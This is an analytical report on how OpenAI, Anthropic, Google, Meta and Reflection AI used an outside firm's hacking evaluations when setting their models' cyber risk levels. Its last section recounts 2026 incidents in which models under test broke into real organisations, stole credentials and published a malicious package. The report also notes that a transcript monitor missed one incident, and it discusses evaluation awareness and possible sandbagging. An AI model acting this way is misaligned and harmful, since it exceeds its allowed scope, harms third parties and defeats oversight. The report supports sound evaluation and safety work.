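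| GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-final version | 86% | 72% | 53% | None solved | – | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.5 | Comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 92% | 54% | About 25% of attempts | 11 of 205 | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Without the cyber safeguards used at release | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 solved; 28% of attempts | 19 of 197 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not specified | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 solved; 59% of attempts | 86 of 226 | Critical |

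The sources give uneven detail about which model versions were tested. Irregular described its setup for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Sol, in its own post. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't specify whether the version of GPT-6 Astra that Irregular tested had safeguards. It does specify that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model's biological abilities, used a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one, with the production classifiers off.

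OpenAI reports Irregular's scores more fully than its judgements. The GPT-5.3-Codex card gives the firm's figures but no verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes Irregular's view that GPT-5.6 Sol was as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, but omits its finding of "capabilities relevant to offensive cyber misuse". The GPT-6 Astra card includes Irregular's main reservation, that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, but omits its warning of "meaningful risk to real-world systems". Readers can find both omitted statements on Irregular's website.

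The GPT-5.6 card also seems to describe some of the findings more mildly than Irregular does. It mentions a database flaw that let read-only users change and delete data. Irregular says that what is apparently the same flaw let these users run operating-system commands on the server. The firm estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it.

Irregular has listed fewer weaknesses as the models' scores have risen. GPT-5.2-Codex couldn't combine its skills into a complete attack. GPT-5.6 Sol could in some scenarios, but Irregular still found it unreliable at many types of operation and weak at attacking hardened targets, staying hidden and making quick decisions. Irregular's overall assessment of GPT-6 Astra mentions only one weakness, its lack of success against fully hardened targets. This assessment is a little generous, since the model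 scored no better than GPT-5.3-Codex at avoiding detection.

### Where the scores can't be compared

Reading down the columns of the table can be misleading because Irregular kept changing its tests. Several of its scores for the same model changed noticeably from one report to the next:

| Model and test | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, network tasks | 79% | 68% |
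| GPT-5.2-Codex, vulnerability tasks | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CyScenarioBench | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all FrontierCyber challenges | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hard FrontierCyber challenges | 6% | 17% |

The change is most striking on the Hard challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate nearly tripled between July and September, perhaps partly because Irregular had moved some challenges between difficulty groups. GPT-6 Astra's 39% success rate on these challenges was a little over twice GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same version of the benchmark. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 6% from July would make it seem more than six times as high.

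Test conditions also changed. GPT-5.3-Codex could search the web, and when it gave up or asked for hints, Irregular restarted it and let it continue. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra without public internet access, after a configuration error earlier in the summer let models reach real websites from its test environment. The most reliable comparisons are therefore between models that Irregular tested side by side for the same system card, though even those tests sometimes used different harnesses.

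### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but took the precaution because it was the first to pass all three internal thresholds.

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the CTFs. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. GPT-5.3-Codex improved much more on the Cyber Range, where it solved 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

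In one of the new successes, the model noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned, and used a flaw in it to take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them the memory addresses they needed.

Irregular's scores gave much less reason to raise the level. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on network tasks, above GPT-5.2-Codex's 68% but below the 100% of the older GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than both on vulnerability tasks, with 72% against 75% and 80%. All three models scored about the same on evasion. Even allowing for the different harnesses, these figures alone would not suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a new level.

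The results on complete attacks differed even more. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's Cyber Range scenarios and none of those in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. OpenAI admits that its ranges lack the defences and distractions of a real network, which makes the right path easier to find. CyScenarioBench is designed to include both. Irregular's result was arguably the better evidence of whether the model could automate an operation against a reasonably hardened target, and it suggested that the model could not.

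OpenAI reported this result without discussing the conflict, but its decision was reasonable. A model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which CyScenarioBench isn't designed to measure. OpenAI was also asking whether it could rule out High, so one set of failed scenarios needn't outweigh three passed tests.

OpenAI gave Irregular's tests little formal weight when it set GPT-5.3-Codex's capability level, and the system card uses the findings only as background. Earlier models had stayed below High after missing an internal threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex failed every scenario in Irregular's suite and its level did not change.

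The precaution soon looked wise. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released on 5 March, was the first model for which Irregular reported completed scenarios. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. If OpenAI had waited for Irregular's result before moving to High, it would have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the additional safeguards.

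These safeguards were fairly light for ordinary users. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. People who often used it for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: below Critical

By July 2026, OpenAI was no longer in doubt about the High level, but it still had to determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached Critical. OpenAI had the model search for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. The model found promising flaws and sometimes gained partial control over the target, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model had not reached Critical.

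Irregular's findings were more alarming in one respect, because its tests produced working attacks on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited unknown flaws in a widely used database and in fully updated phones. On the phones, a malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files. Systems like these might well count as "critical", and Irregular says the targets kept their production defences.

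That isn't enough to make the model Critical, though. OpenAI's definition requires exploits of every severity in "many" hardened systems, and Irregular had reported clear limitations against hardened targets. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, and OpenAI had kept it at High. Irregular's results gave OpenAI's decision some support, but someone who read the definition more strictly could have found them worrying.

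A table in the card assigns OpenAI's tests to the High level, the Critical level, or an "informational" group with no threshold. Irregular's suites aren't in the table but appear later, under external evaluations, followed by results from the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI doesn't say how many FrontierCyber challenges or scenarios the model would have had to solve to make it reconsider. One reasonable reading is that the outside findings confirmed a decision that OpenAI based on its own tests.

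### GPT-6 Astra: Critical

OpenAI first announced its concern about GPT-6 Astra in early August, when preliminary evaluation results were so strong that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes these evaluations as internal. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and promised that government agencies and independent safety organisations would test the model's cyber abilities before release.

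On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't name any outside firm that tested the model's hacking ability. It mentions "expert-driven assessments", which could include Irregular's work, but all the examples it gives seem to come from its own tests.

One of those examples was ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited another from 2024 that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a smaller test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unreported flaws.

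The strongest evidence came from attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the problem. The company's experts supervised but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

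This is strong evidence of skill, but applying the definition still took judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. The experts also helped the model slightly by telling it that the first build was too easy. Neither point is a strong reason for a lower level, because OpenAI's other tests showed similar ability on various other software.

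The system card followed on 3 September. In it, OpenAI includes Irregular's testing among the expert-led assessments in its evaluation, which gives the firm a larger stated role than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular's result seems to contradict OpenAI's own on the point that matters most for Critical.

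The two companies may have tested different things. Irregular ran 226 FrontierCyber challenges, so it probably couldn't give each one as much effort as OpenAI gave its browser and operating system. Irregular also tested without internet access, and its "fully hardened" may be stricter than OpenAI's "hardened". Because Astra succeeded in OpenAI's tests, its failures in Irregular's are weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

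A model can also reach Critical by carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish, and Irregular's scenarios could have mattered for that condition. OpenAI's internal tests in this card nearly all measure finding and exploiting software flaws. CyScenarioBench is the only test in the card's cyber capability section that measures long, multi-stage operations, and Astra solved nine of its ten scenarios. OpenAI doesn't cite this result as a reason for the designation, and didn't need to, because meeting either condition is enough.

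### The two decisions side by side

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's decision | High, because it couldn't rule this out | Critical, because it believed the model met the definition |
| Main internal evidence | Passed the thresholds on CTFs, CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range | Working exploits for unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system |
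| Irregular's evidence for a higher level | Better network score than GPT-5.2-Codex | 86 FrontierCyber challenges and nine scenarios solved |
| Irregular's evidence against it | No scenario solved; vulnerability score below both older models | No success against fully hardened targets |
| Stated role of Irregular's tests | Reported, with no stated link to the decision | Part of the overall evaluation, but not singled out as a reason |

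In both cases, OpenAI chose the higher level, which counts in its favour. To avoid additional safeguards, it could have cited Irregular's failed scenarios in February or the unsolved Elite challenges in September as outside evidence for the lower level.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would let an outside result raise a model's level when its own tests suggested a lower one. None of these cards describes such a case, which would be the best evidence that outside tests influence its decisions. The closest case is GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's tests produced working attacks on real systems and OpenAI's own campaign had produced none, but both companies agreed that the model struggled with hardened targets.

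Irregular's findings may have had more influence than the cards show. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the internal reports on safeguards that it gives the Safety Advisory Group, and the group may discuss outside results without making those discussions public. It is also unclear when Irregular tested Astra, since neither the firm's post nor the section about it in OpenAI's card gives dates. The card came out two days after the designation, so Irregular had probably reported at least its main results before the designation, but OpenAI had already suspected for several weeks that the model was Critical.

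The designation affected how OpenAI released Astra but didn't stop the release. OpenAI delayed parts of the work while it strengthened the safeguards, then at first limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. It justified the release by arguing that these protections reduced the risk enough. Irregular's tests measured capability, so they couldn't show whether that was true.

### The models after GPT-6 Astra

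Later in September, OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card and placed both at High. It cited no outside firm on their hacking abilities and relied instead on its automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna did worse. On the recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, GPT-6 Sol at most 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna never. The Safety Advisory Group considered this sufficient evidence that both were below Critical.

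This was a reasonable way to save effort on models that were clearly weaker than one OpenAI had just examined closely. It also confirms that OpenAI doesn't require an outside cyber test to assign a level.

OpenAI used outside testers again for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and designated both models Critical. According to Zvi's account of the system card, Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI called the new models its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks.

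Both claims may be true, since GPT-6 Astra had left little room for improvement on Irregular's tests outside evasion and FrontierCyber. But on the UK institute's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra took longer to break in and cost more than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have held back on Irregular's tests. Zvi suspects it did so in biology, but he doesn't claim this about Irregular's tests.

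Irregular's findings could hardly have changed the new models' cyber level under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this time. The models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had no reason to give them a lower level, and even much better results couldn't have raised it because the framework has no cyber level above Critical. Zvi suggests that OpenAI should perhaps add a higher one.

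## How have Anthropic, Google, Meta and Reflection AI used the findings?

OpenAI publishes Irregular's scores in its system cards, although it sets a model's cyber level mainly from its own tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Reflection AI have published outside findings less regularly. Reflection's report on Beam is the easiest to learn from because it gives the outside firm's result and judgement alongside Reflection's own rating.

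### Anthropic

Irregular lists three evaluations of Anthropic's models in 2025. In February, then called Pattern Labs, it took part in the security evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It simulated every stage of an attack and used SOLVE, a difficulty score it had introduced two weeks earlier. In July it reported on how Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did on 48 challenges in web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering, network attacks and binary exploitation (attacks on compiled programs). It found significant improvements over earlier models and said that Anthropic's model card described the suite at length. At the end of September it announced an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

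Irregular claimed a smaller part in the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In early December 2025, it wrote that the system card described how Anthropic had used SOLVE to measure the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Anthropic ran the challenges and interpreted the scores itself, the findings were its own, even though the scale came from outside.

Indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic had not published a CyScenarioBench score for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Meta later compared its own model with competitors' and took several of their scores from system cards. It took Claude's Cybench and CyberGym results from Anthropic's card and a CyScenarioBench figure from OpenAI's, but left Claude's CyScenarioBench entry blank.

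When Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had performed better on CyScenarioBench. This doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the test of Claude Opus 4.6 or used the result, because a firm can test a publicly available model without being hired to.

Outside evidence on Mythos Preview came from XBOW, which examined the model at Anthropic's invitation, and AISI, which ran both CTF challenges and multi-step attack simulations on it. No Irregular score was published for the model, but Irregular was still supplying test environments to Anthropic that spring, including those from which Claude models later reached real organisations. It is unverified whether Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 report any testing firm's cyber results.

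Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, determines how much effect an outside finding can have. The versions that applied to Anthropic's 2025 models listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but set no cyber threshold at which stronger safeguards became mandatory, as they did for chemical and biological weapons. A testing firm's result could therefore influence how closely Anthropic monitored a model or whom it gave access, but couldn't trigger mandatory safeguards.

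This let Anthropic respond to a worrying result without first deciding whether the model met a definition, but outsiders could not tell what result would prompt a response. With OpenAI, readers can at least compare the scores with a published description of "High" or "Critical" and disagree with the company's conclusion.

### Google

Google DeepMind's best-documented use of the firm's work is in the paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who all worked at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs and drew the conclusions themselves.

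The researchers wanted to know how much easier and less expensive AI could make an attack. They analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and selected seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or expertise. For example, an expert may need months to discover an unknown vulnerability. If a model can do that in a day, many more people can carry out the attack. Speeding up a stage that was already easy makes little difference.

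Gemini solved 11 of the 50 challenges:

| Difficulty | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| All | 11 of 50 | 22% |

The overall rate reflects the mix of challenges as much as the model's ability. More than half of the challenges were Medium, and weighting each difficulty level equally would raise the average from 22% to 43%. The model had one success in 12 on Hard challenges, so its true success rate on challenges like these could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%.

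Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current models mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. They also argued that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after a break-in). They intended these conclusions mainly for defenders deciding where to spend money. They did not use the results to decide whether Google should release a model.

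Their method would suit a release decision fairly well, though, because Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is about expected harm rather than success rates. Their proposed "cost differential score" combines measures such as how long the model takes compared with a person and how easily it can repeat the attack on other targets. This would get closer to measuring expected harm, but Google would still have to estimate how many more attacks would happen if they became cheaper.

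Google has published much less about outside cyber tests of its later models, and gave no details of Dreadnode's work on Gemini 3. Irregular ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on CyScenarioBench, where the model did better than GLM-5.2, but Google may not have commissioned the test. Neither case shows that an outside hacking test affected a Gemini release, and it is unverified whether Google's safety reports on Gemini 4 name an outside cyber tester.

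### Meta

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rates Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower". It gives three reasons: the model fell well short of the abilities needed to automate the attacks in Meta's safety framework, it refused nearly all requests for serious cyber misuse, and Meta monitored its use. Irregular has also published its own view of the model.

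| Test | Muse Spark | Competing model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 93.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 66.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% | 11.0% (GPT-5.4) |

Meta points out that the tests differed. Anthropic used only 37 of Cybench's 40 challenges for Claude. This hardly matters, because Claude would have scored about 86% even if it had failed the other three every time. The CyScenarioBench comparison is less certain because GPT-5.4 attempted 11 scenarios in an earlier version of the suite, solving five at least once, while Muse Spark attempted ten.

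The number of attempts matters here too. GPT-5.4 averaged 11% and solved five scenarios, which implies that it succeeded in roughly a quarter of its attempts at those five, if every scenario counts equally. An equally good model would have about a 25% chance of solving no scenarios with one attempt at each, and about a 2% chance with three.

The scenario result is particularly relevant to Meta, whose first cyber threshold is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. A model that can't complete a simulated attack probably can't do this either.

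Meta says it tested Muse Spark's capabilities "as-is", so the model presumably kept its safety training, which could have lowered its scores if it declined some tasks. Meta reports refusal and error rates for its cyber tests in an appendix, while many developers leave such rates out.

Muse Spark may also have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark showed awareness of being evaluated more often than any model it had tested before. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. Meta found little sign that Muse Spark was deliberately underperforming on its dangerous-capability tests, but acknowledged that it couldn't rule out a more sophisticated strategy.

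Irregular reports in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once. On narrow tasks, it handled well-known techniques such as timing attacks, which extract secrets from how long a system takes to respond. In the scenarios, it did competent reconnaissance and sometimes got in, but it never completed an attack. Irregular called these results consistent with Meta's assessment and judged that Muse Spark "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape in its current form".

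Muse Spark 1.1, the successor, was noticeably better. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published in July 2026, reports that the model had success rates of at least 75% on tasks and completed one scenario. Irregular thought it notably helped highly skilled practitioners with complex work, but was less useful for automating whole attacks or helping less capable people. The firm again concluded that the model didn't materially change the threat landscape.

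That verdict is defensible, but it shows how loosely the phrase can be interpreted. Highly skilled attackers often attack the most valuable targets, so helping them could cause considerable harm even if beginners gain nothing. Irregular may have meant that stronger models were already available. Two weeks earlier, it had published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed seven scenarios.

Meta's tests for chemical and biological risks couldn't rule out that Muse Spark was "high risk" before safeguards. Meta added safeguards and then released the model. It might well do the same after an alarming cyber result from outside testers, but it didn't face one with Muse Spark.

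### Reflection AI

Reflection ran 50 of Irregular's challenges to measure Beam's hacking ability, and Irregular used its challenges in a separate evaluation of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, covers both.

In Reflection's own run, 40 of the challenges were single-skill tasks and ten came from CyScenarioBench. Beam worked alone on an isolated machine and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved nine of 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. No model Reflection compared solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second-most. It failed the only expert challenge.

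Reflection says that Beam "reliably handles" routine exploitation. This is generous, since Beam was weak on the easy challenges and most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. Oddly, Beam was relatively strong on the hard challenges. Refusals may partly explain this pattern. In Reflection's conversation tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests. Reflection gives refusal rates for several of its biology tests but not for the hacking challenges, so readers can't tell whether Beam failed the easy ones because it couldn't solve them or because it refused.

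Irregular's evaluation covered vulnerability research, network attacks, evasion and longer operations. Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across task categories, and it completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks, but couldn't plan and carry out a realistic operation by itself.

The two sets of results agree on the main point, but they aren't fully independent, because Irregular wrote the challenges for both. They may also differ slightly, since Irregular saw Beam complete none of the scenarios, while Reflection says those in its own run remained "mostly unsolved", which could mean that Beam solved one or two. Differences in harness, attempts or choice of scenarios could easily explain any difference in results.

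Reflection then rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited" under its Open Safety Framework, meaning that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat landscape "relative to comparable open-weight models". The framework's "Critical" rating is for a model that contributes decisively to a severe attack, or to a broader advantage for attackers, in a way that wasn't possible with models already available.

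Reflection calls Irregular's findings consistent with the "Limited" rating but doesn't say that they determined it. The rating also depends on things that hacking tests don't measure, including how much Beam adds to the tools attackers already have and how much its release helps defenders.

The comparison group also affects the rating. Reflection found that Beam outperformed every Western open-weight model on the 50 challenges but fell short of the best open-weight models overall. Comparing Beam with all open-weight models makes more sense than comparing it only with Western ones, because criminals can download Chinese models too. But a relative standard gets weaker as the field advances. Several developers could each release a model no more dangerous than the others and call the added risk limited, while the total risk kept growing.

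Irregular has now used nearly the same verdict for three models with rather different results:

| Model | Single-skill tasks | Scenarios completed | Who benefits, according to Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Four of six hard or expert tasks solved at least once | None | A skilled operator, on narrow tasks |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | At least 75% success | One | Highly skilled practitioners, on complex tasks |
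| Beam | 43% to 60% average success | None | Skilled operators, on narrow tasks |

Beam is probably the weakest of the three at single tasks, though Irregular may have changed the tests between evaluations. Based on these numbers, the verdict on Beam looks the most likely to be right. But Beam is also the only one of the three whose weights Reflection or Meta has released for anyone to modify.

### What the Beam verdict covers after release

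Irregular's verdict applies to Beam "in its tested form". For a closed model, this is a fairly minor qualification, because customers can use only what the developer serves them. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can add filters, limit access or withdraw it. Reflection can't do any of this for copies of Beam that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, says that nobody can recall such a model and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by training it further.

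Reflection encourages people to train Beam further for legitimate purposes. It describes the model as a base for fine-tuning, worked with partners to support fine-tuning, and released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* does not describe any cyber test of a version trained further to hack. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its open-weight model gpt-oss further before release to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

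An attacker could change Beam in several ways, and the existing tests cover some of them better than others.

The easiest change is to remove the refusals, which matters a lot for misuse because a criminal would no longer need to get around them. Whether this changes Irregular's verdict depends on whether refusals lowered the scores. If Beam fully attempted every challenge, the verdict already describes a model without refusals. If it refused some of them, the verdict is too favourable.

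An attacker could also teach Beam new skills. Reflection left exploit collections, malware source code and similar material out of the training data. Undoing that omission is harder than undoing refusal training, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But much of the material is public, and CTF challenges suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the model found the flag and reward it. Reflection also found that Beam's general abilities kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off, so a well-funded group could presumably continue the training. Few criminals could repeat Reflection's training, which used about 10,500 high-end chips over four weeks, but training for a single narrow skill should take far less computing power.

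A better harness could help an attacker without any change to the weights. Reflection used its general-purpose harness, which it hadn't tuned for cybersecurity, and says a stronger one would likely raise Beam's scores. It doubts that this would make Beam an autonomous attacker, and the failed scenarios support that view. However, Beam's weights will still be available as harnesses improve.

Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class need to run. That makes it cheaper to run, so an attacker gets more attempts for the same money. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, four attempts give about a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. Two models with equal success rates can therefore differ in how useful they are to a criminal with a limited budget. Neither of the cyber tests in Reflection's report measures this.

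The best argument for Reflection's rating is that an attacker willing to modify a model would probably start with a better one, such as Kimi K3. This open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Beam has about 501 billion. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 performed strongly on single tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Anyone with enough hardware can already download and modify it, so Beam adds less risk than it would if it were the first capable open-weight model.

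I expect this argument to hold for large, well-equipped groups and to be weaker for people who can run Beam but can't afford a model more than five times its size. "Limited" seems a reasonable rating for the extra risk from the released version. The rating is much weaker evidence of what Beam could do after a determined attacker has spent months improving it. Evaluating a deliberately modified version would have been a better way to find that out than running more tests on the original.

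### How much each developer discloses

The four developers' best-documented cases are hard to compare, because one is a research paper and the others concern releases.

| | Anthropic: Claude 4 | Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | Meta: Muse Spark | Reflection AI: Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the firm named? | Yes, by Irregular itself; in Anthropic's card, unverified | Yes, as the source of the challenges | Yes, by Irregular itself; Meta's scorecard names its benchmark | Yes |
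| Version tested | Unverified | Experimental version | "As-is" in Meta's tests; not specified by Irregular | "Tested form", not specified further |
| Numbers | 48 challenges; scores unverified | 11 of 50 solved, with a breakdown by difficulty | No scenario completed; four of six harder tasks solved | 43% to 60% on tasks; no scenario completed |
| Firm's verdict | Significant improvement over earlier models | None; the authors drew their own conclusions | No material change to the threat landscape | No material change to the threat landscape |
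| Effect on release | No documented effect | None; the test was for research | Agreed with Meta's rating | Agreed with Reflection's rating |

Reflection discloses the most about how the outside firm's findings relate to its own decision. It names the firm, gives the firm's results and verdict, and states the rating they support. OpenAI gives more detailed scores but sometimes leaves out Irregular's verdict. For Meta, readers can find the verdict on Irregular's website.

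Reflection used a pre-launch checkpoint of Beam for one of its biology studies, but its biggest omission is that it doesn't say whether Irregular tested a checkpoint or the final release. Because Beam is an open-weight model, Reflection could easily publish an identifier for the exact files Irregular tested, and anyone could then check whether they match the files available for download.

Neither Meta nor Reflection says what outside result would have changed its rating. Irregular agreed with both companies, so these cases don't show what either company would have done if Irregular had found the model more dangerous than the company did.

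## How did models under test attack real organisations in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during hacking tests in Irregular's environments. Most of the models were looking for the flag on a network that should have been sealed, but a configuration error had given them internet access, and they targeted real systems instead.

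The first disclosure came on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test that involved no outside testing firm. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later, and within a day it had found three attacks that neither it nor Irregular had noticed.

### The incidents in order

| When it happened | Model | What it did | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
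| January | Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | 9 September |
| April or later | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target | 30 July |
| April or later | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems | 30 July |
| April or later | Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | 30 July |
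| Reportedly May | Gemini | Began to break into a real website, then stopped | Mid-September |
| Date not public | OpenAI model, not named | Broke into a site with the same name as the fictional target | 4 August |
| Date not public | Meta model, not named | Broke into an outside company | Early August |

The January incident, the last of Anthropic's four to come to light, arose in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic says only that the same evaluation partner built all four tests in its September assessment, but it had already named Irregular as the partner in the first three. SecurityWeek also names Irregular in *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

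In that test, the Opus 4.6 checkpoint disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but according to SecurityWeek a flaw in the setup kept it running. The model then got onto the internet, entered a third party's system, found a password there and gained administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

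In July, Anthropic dated its earliest incidents to April but did not say which ones they were. Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models, so its runs are the most likely candidates. The model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked that company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three.

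Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

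The internal research model also couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned thousands of real targets, broke into one company's application using well-known techniques, and later stopped on its own.

Much less is public about the other three developers' cases. Globes reports that Google's models detected that they were breaching a real website and stopped the attack on their own. OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July. Its model exploited a basic flaw in a real site, then operated the site with credentials it had found. Irregular also informed Meta, which promised a full report once it had the facts, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. It is unverified whether Meta has published it.

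CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that companies had confirmed were in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post names that model only in connection with a separate incident at AISI. The headline's phrase "sandbox escape" is misleading because no model had to defeat any barrier to get online.

### How Anthropic missed one

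In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs and found six that had led to attacks. In four of the six, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The agent missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents. That batch included the run that led to the January attack, bringing the total to seven. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

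Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other work. A first filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is fairly reassuring, because the method caught all the cases Anthropic already knew about. But in a separate experiment, one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer that reads transcripts could make the same mistake with an undiscovered case.

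### Shared causes

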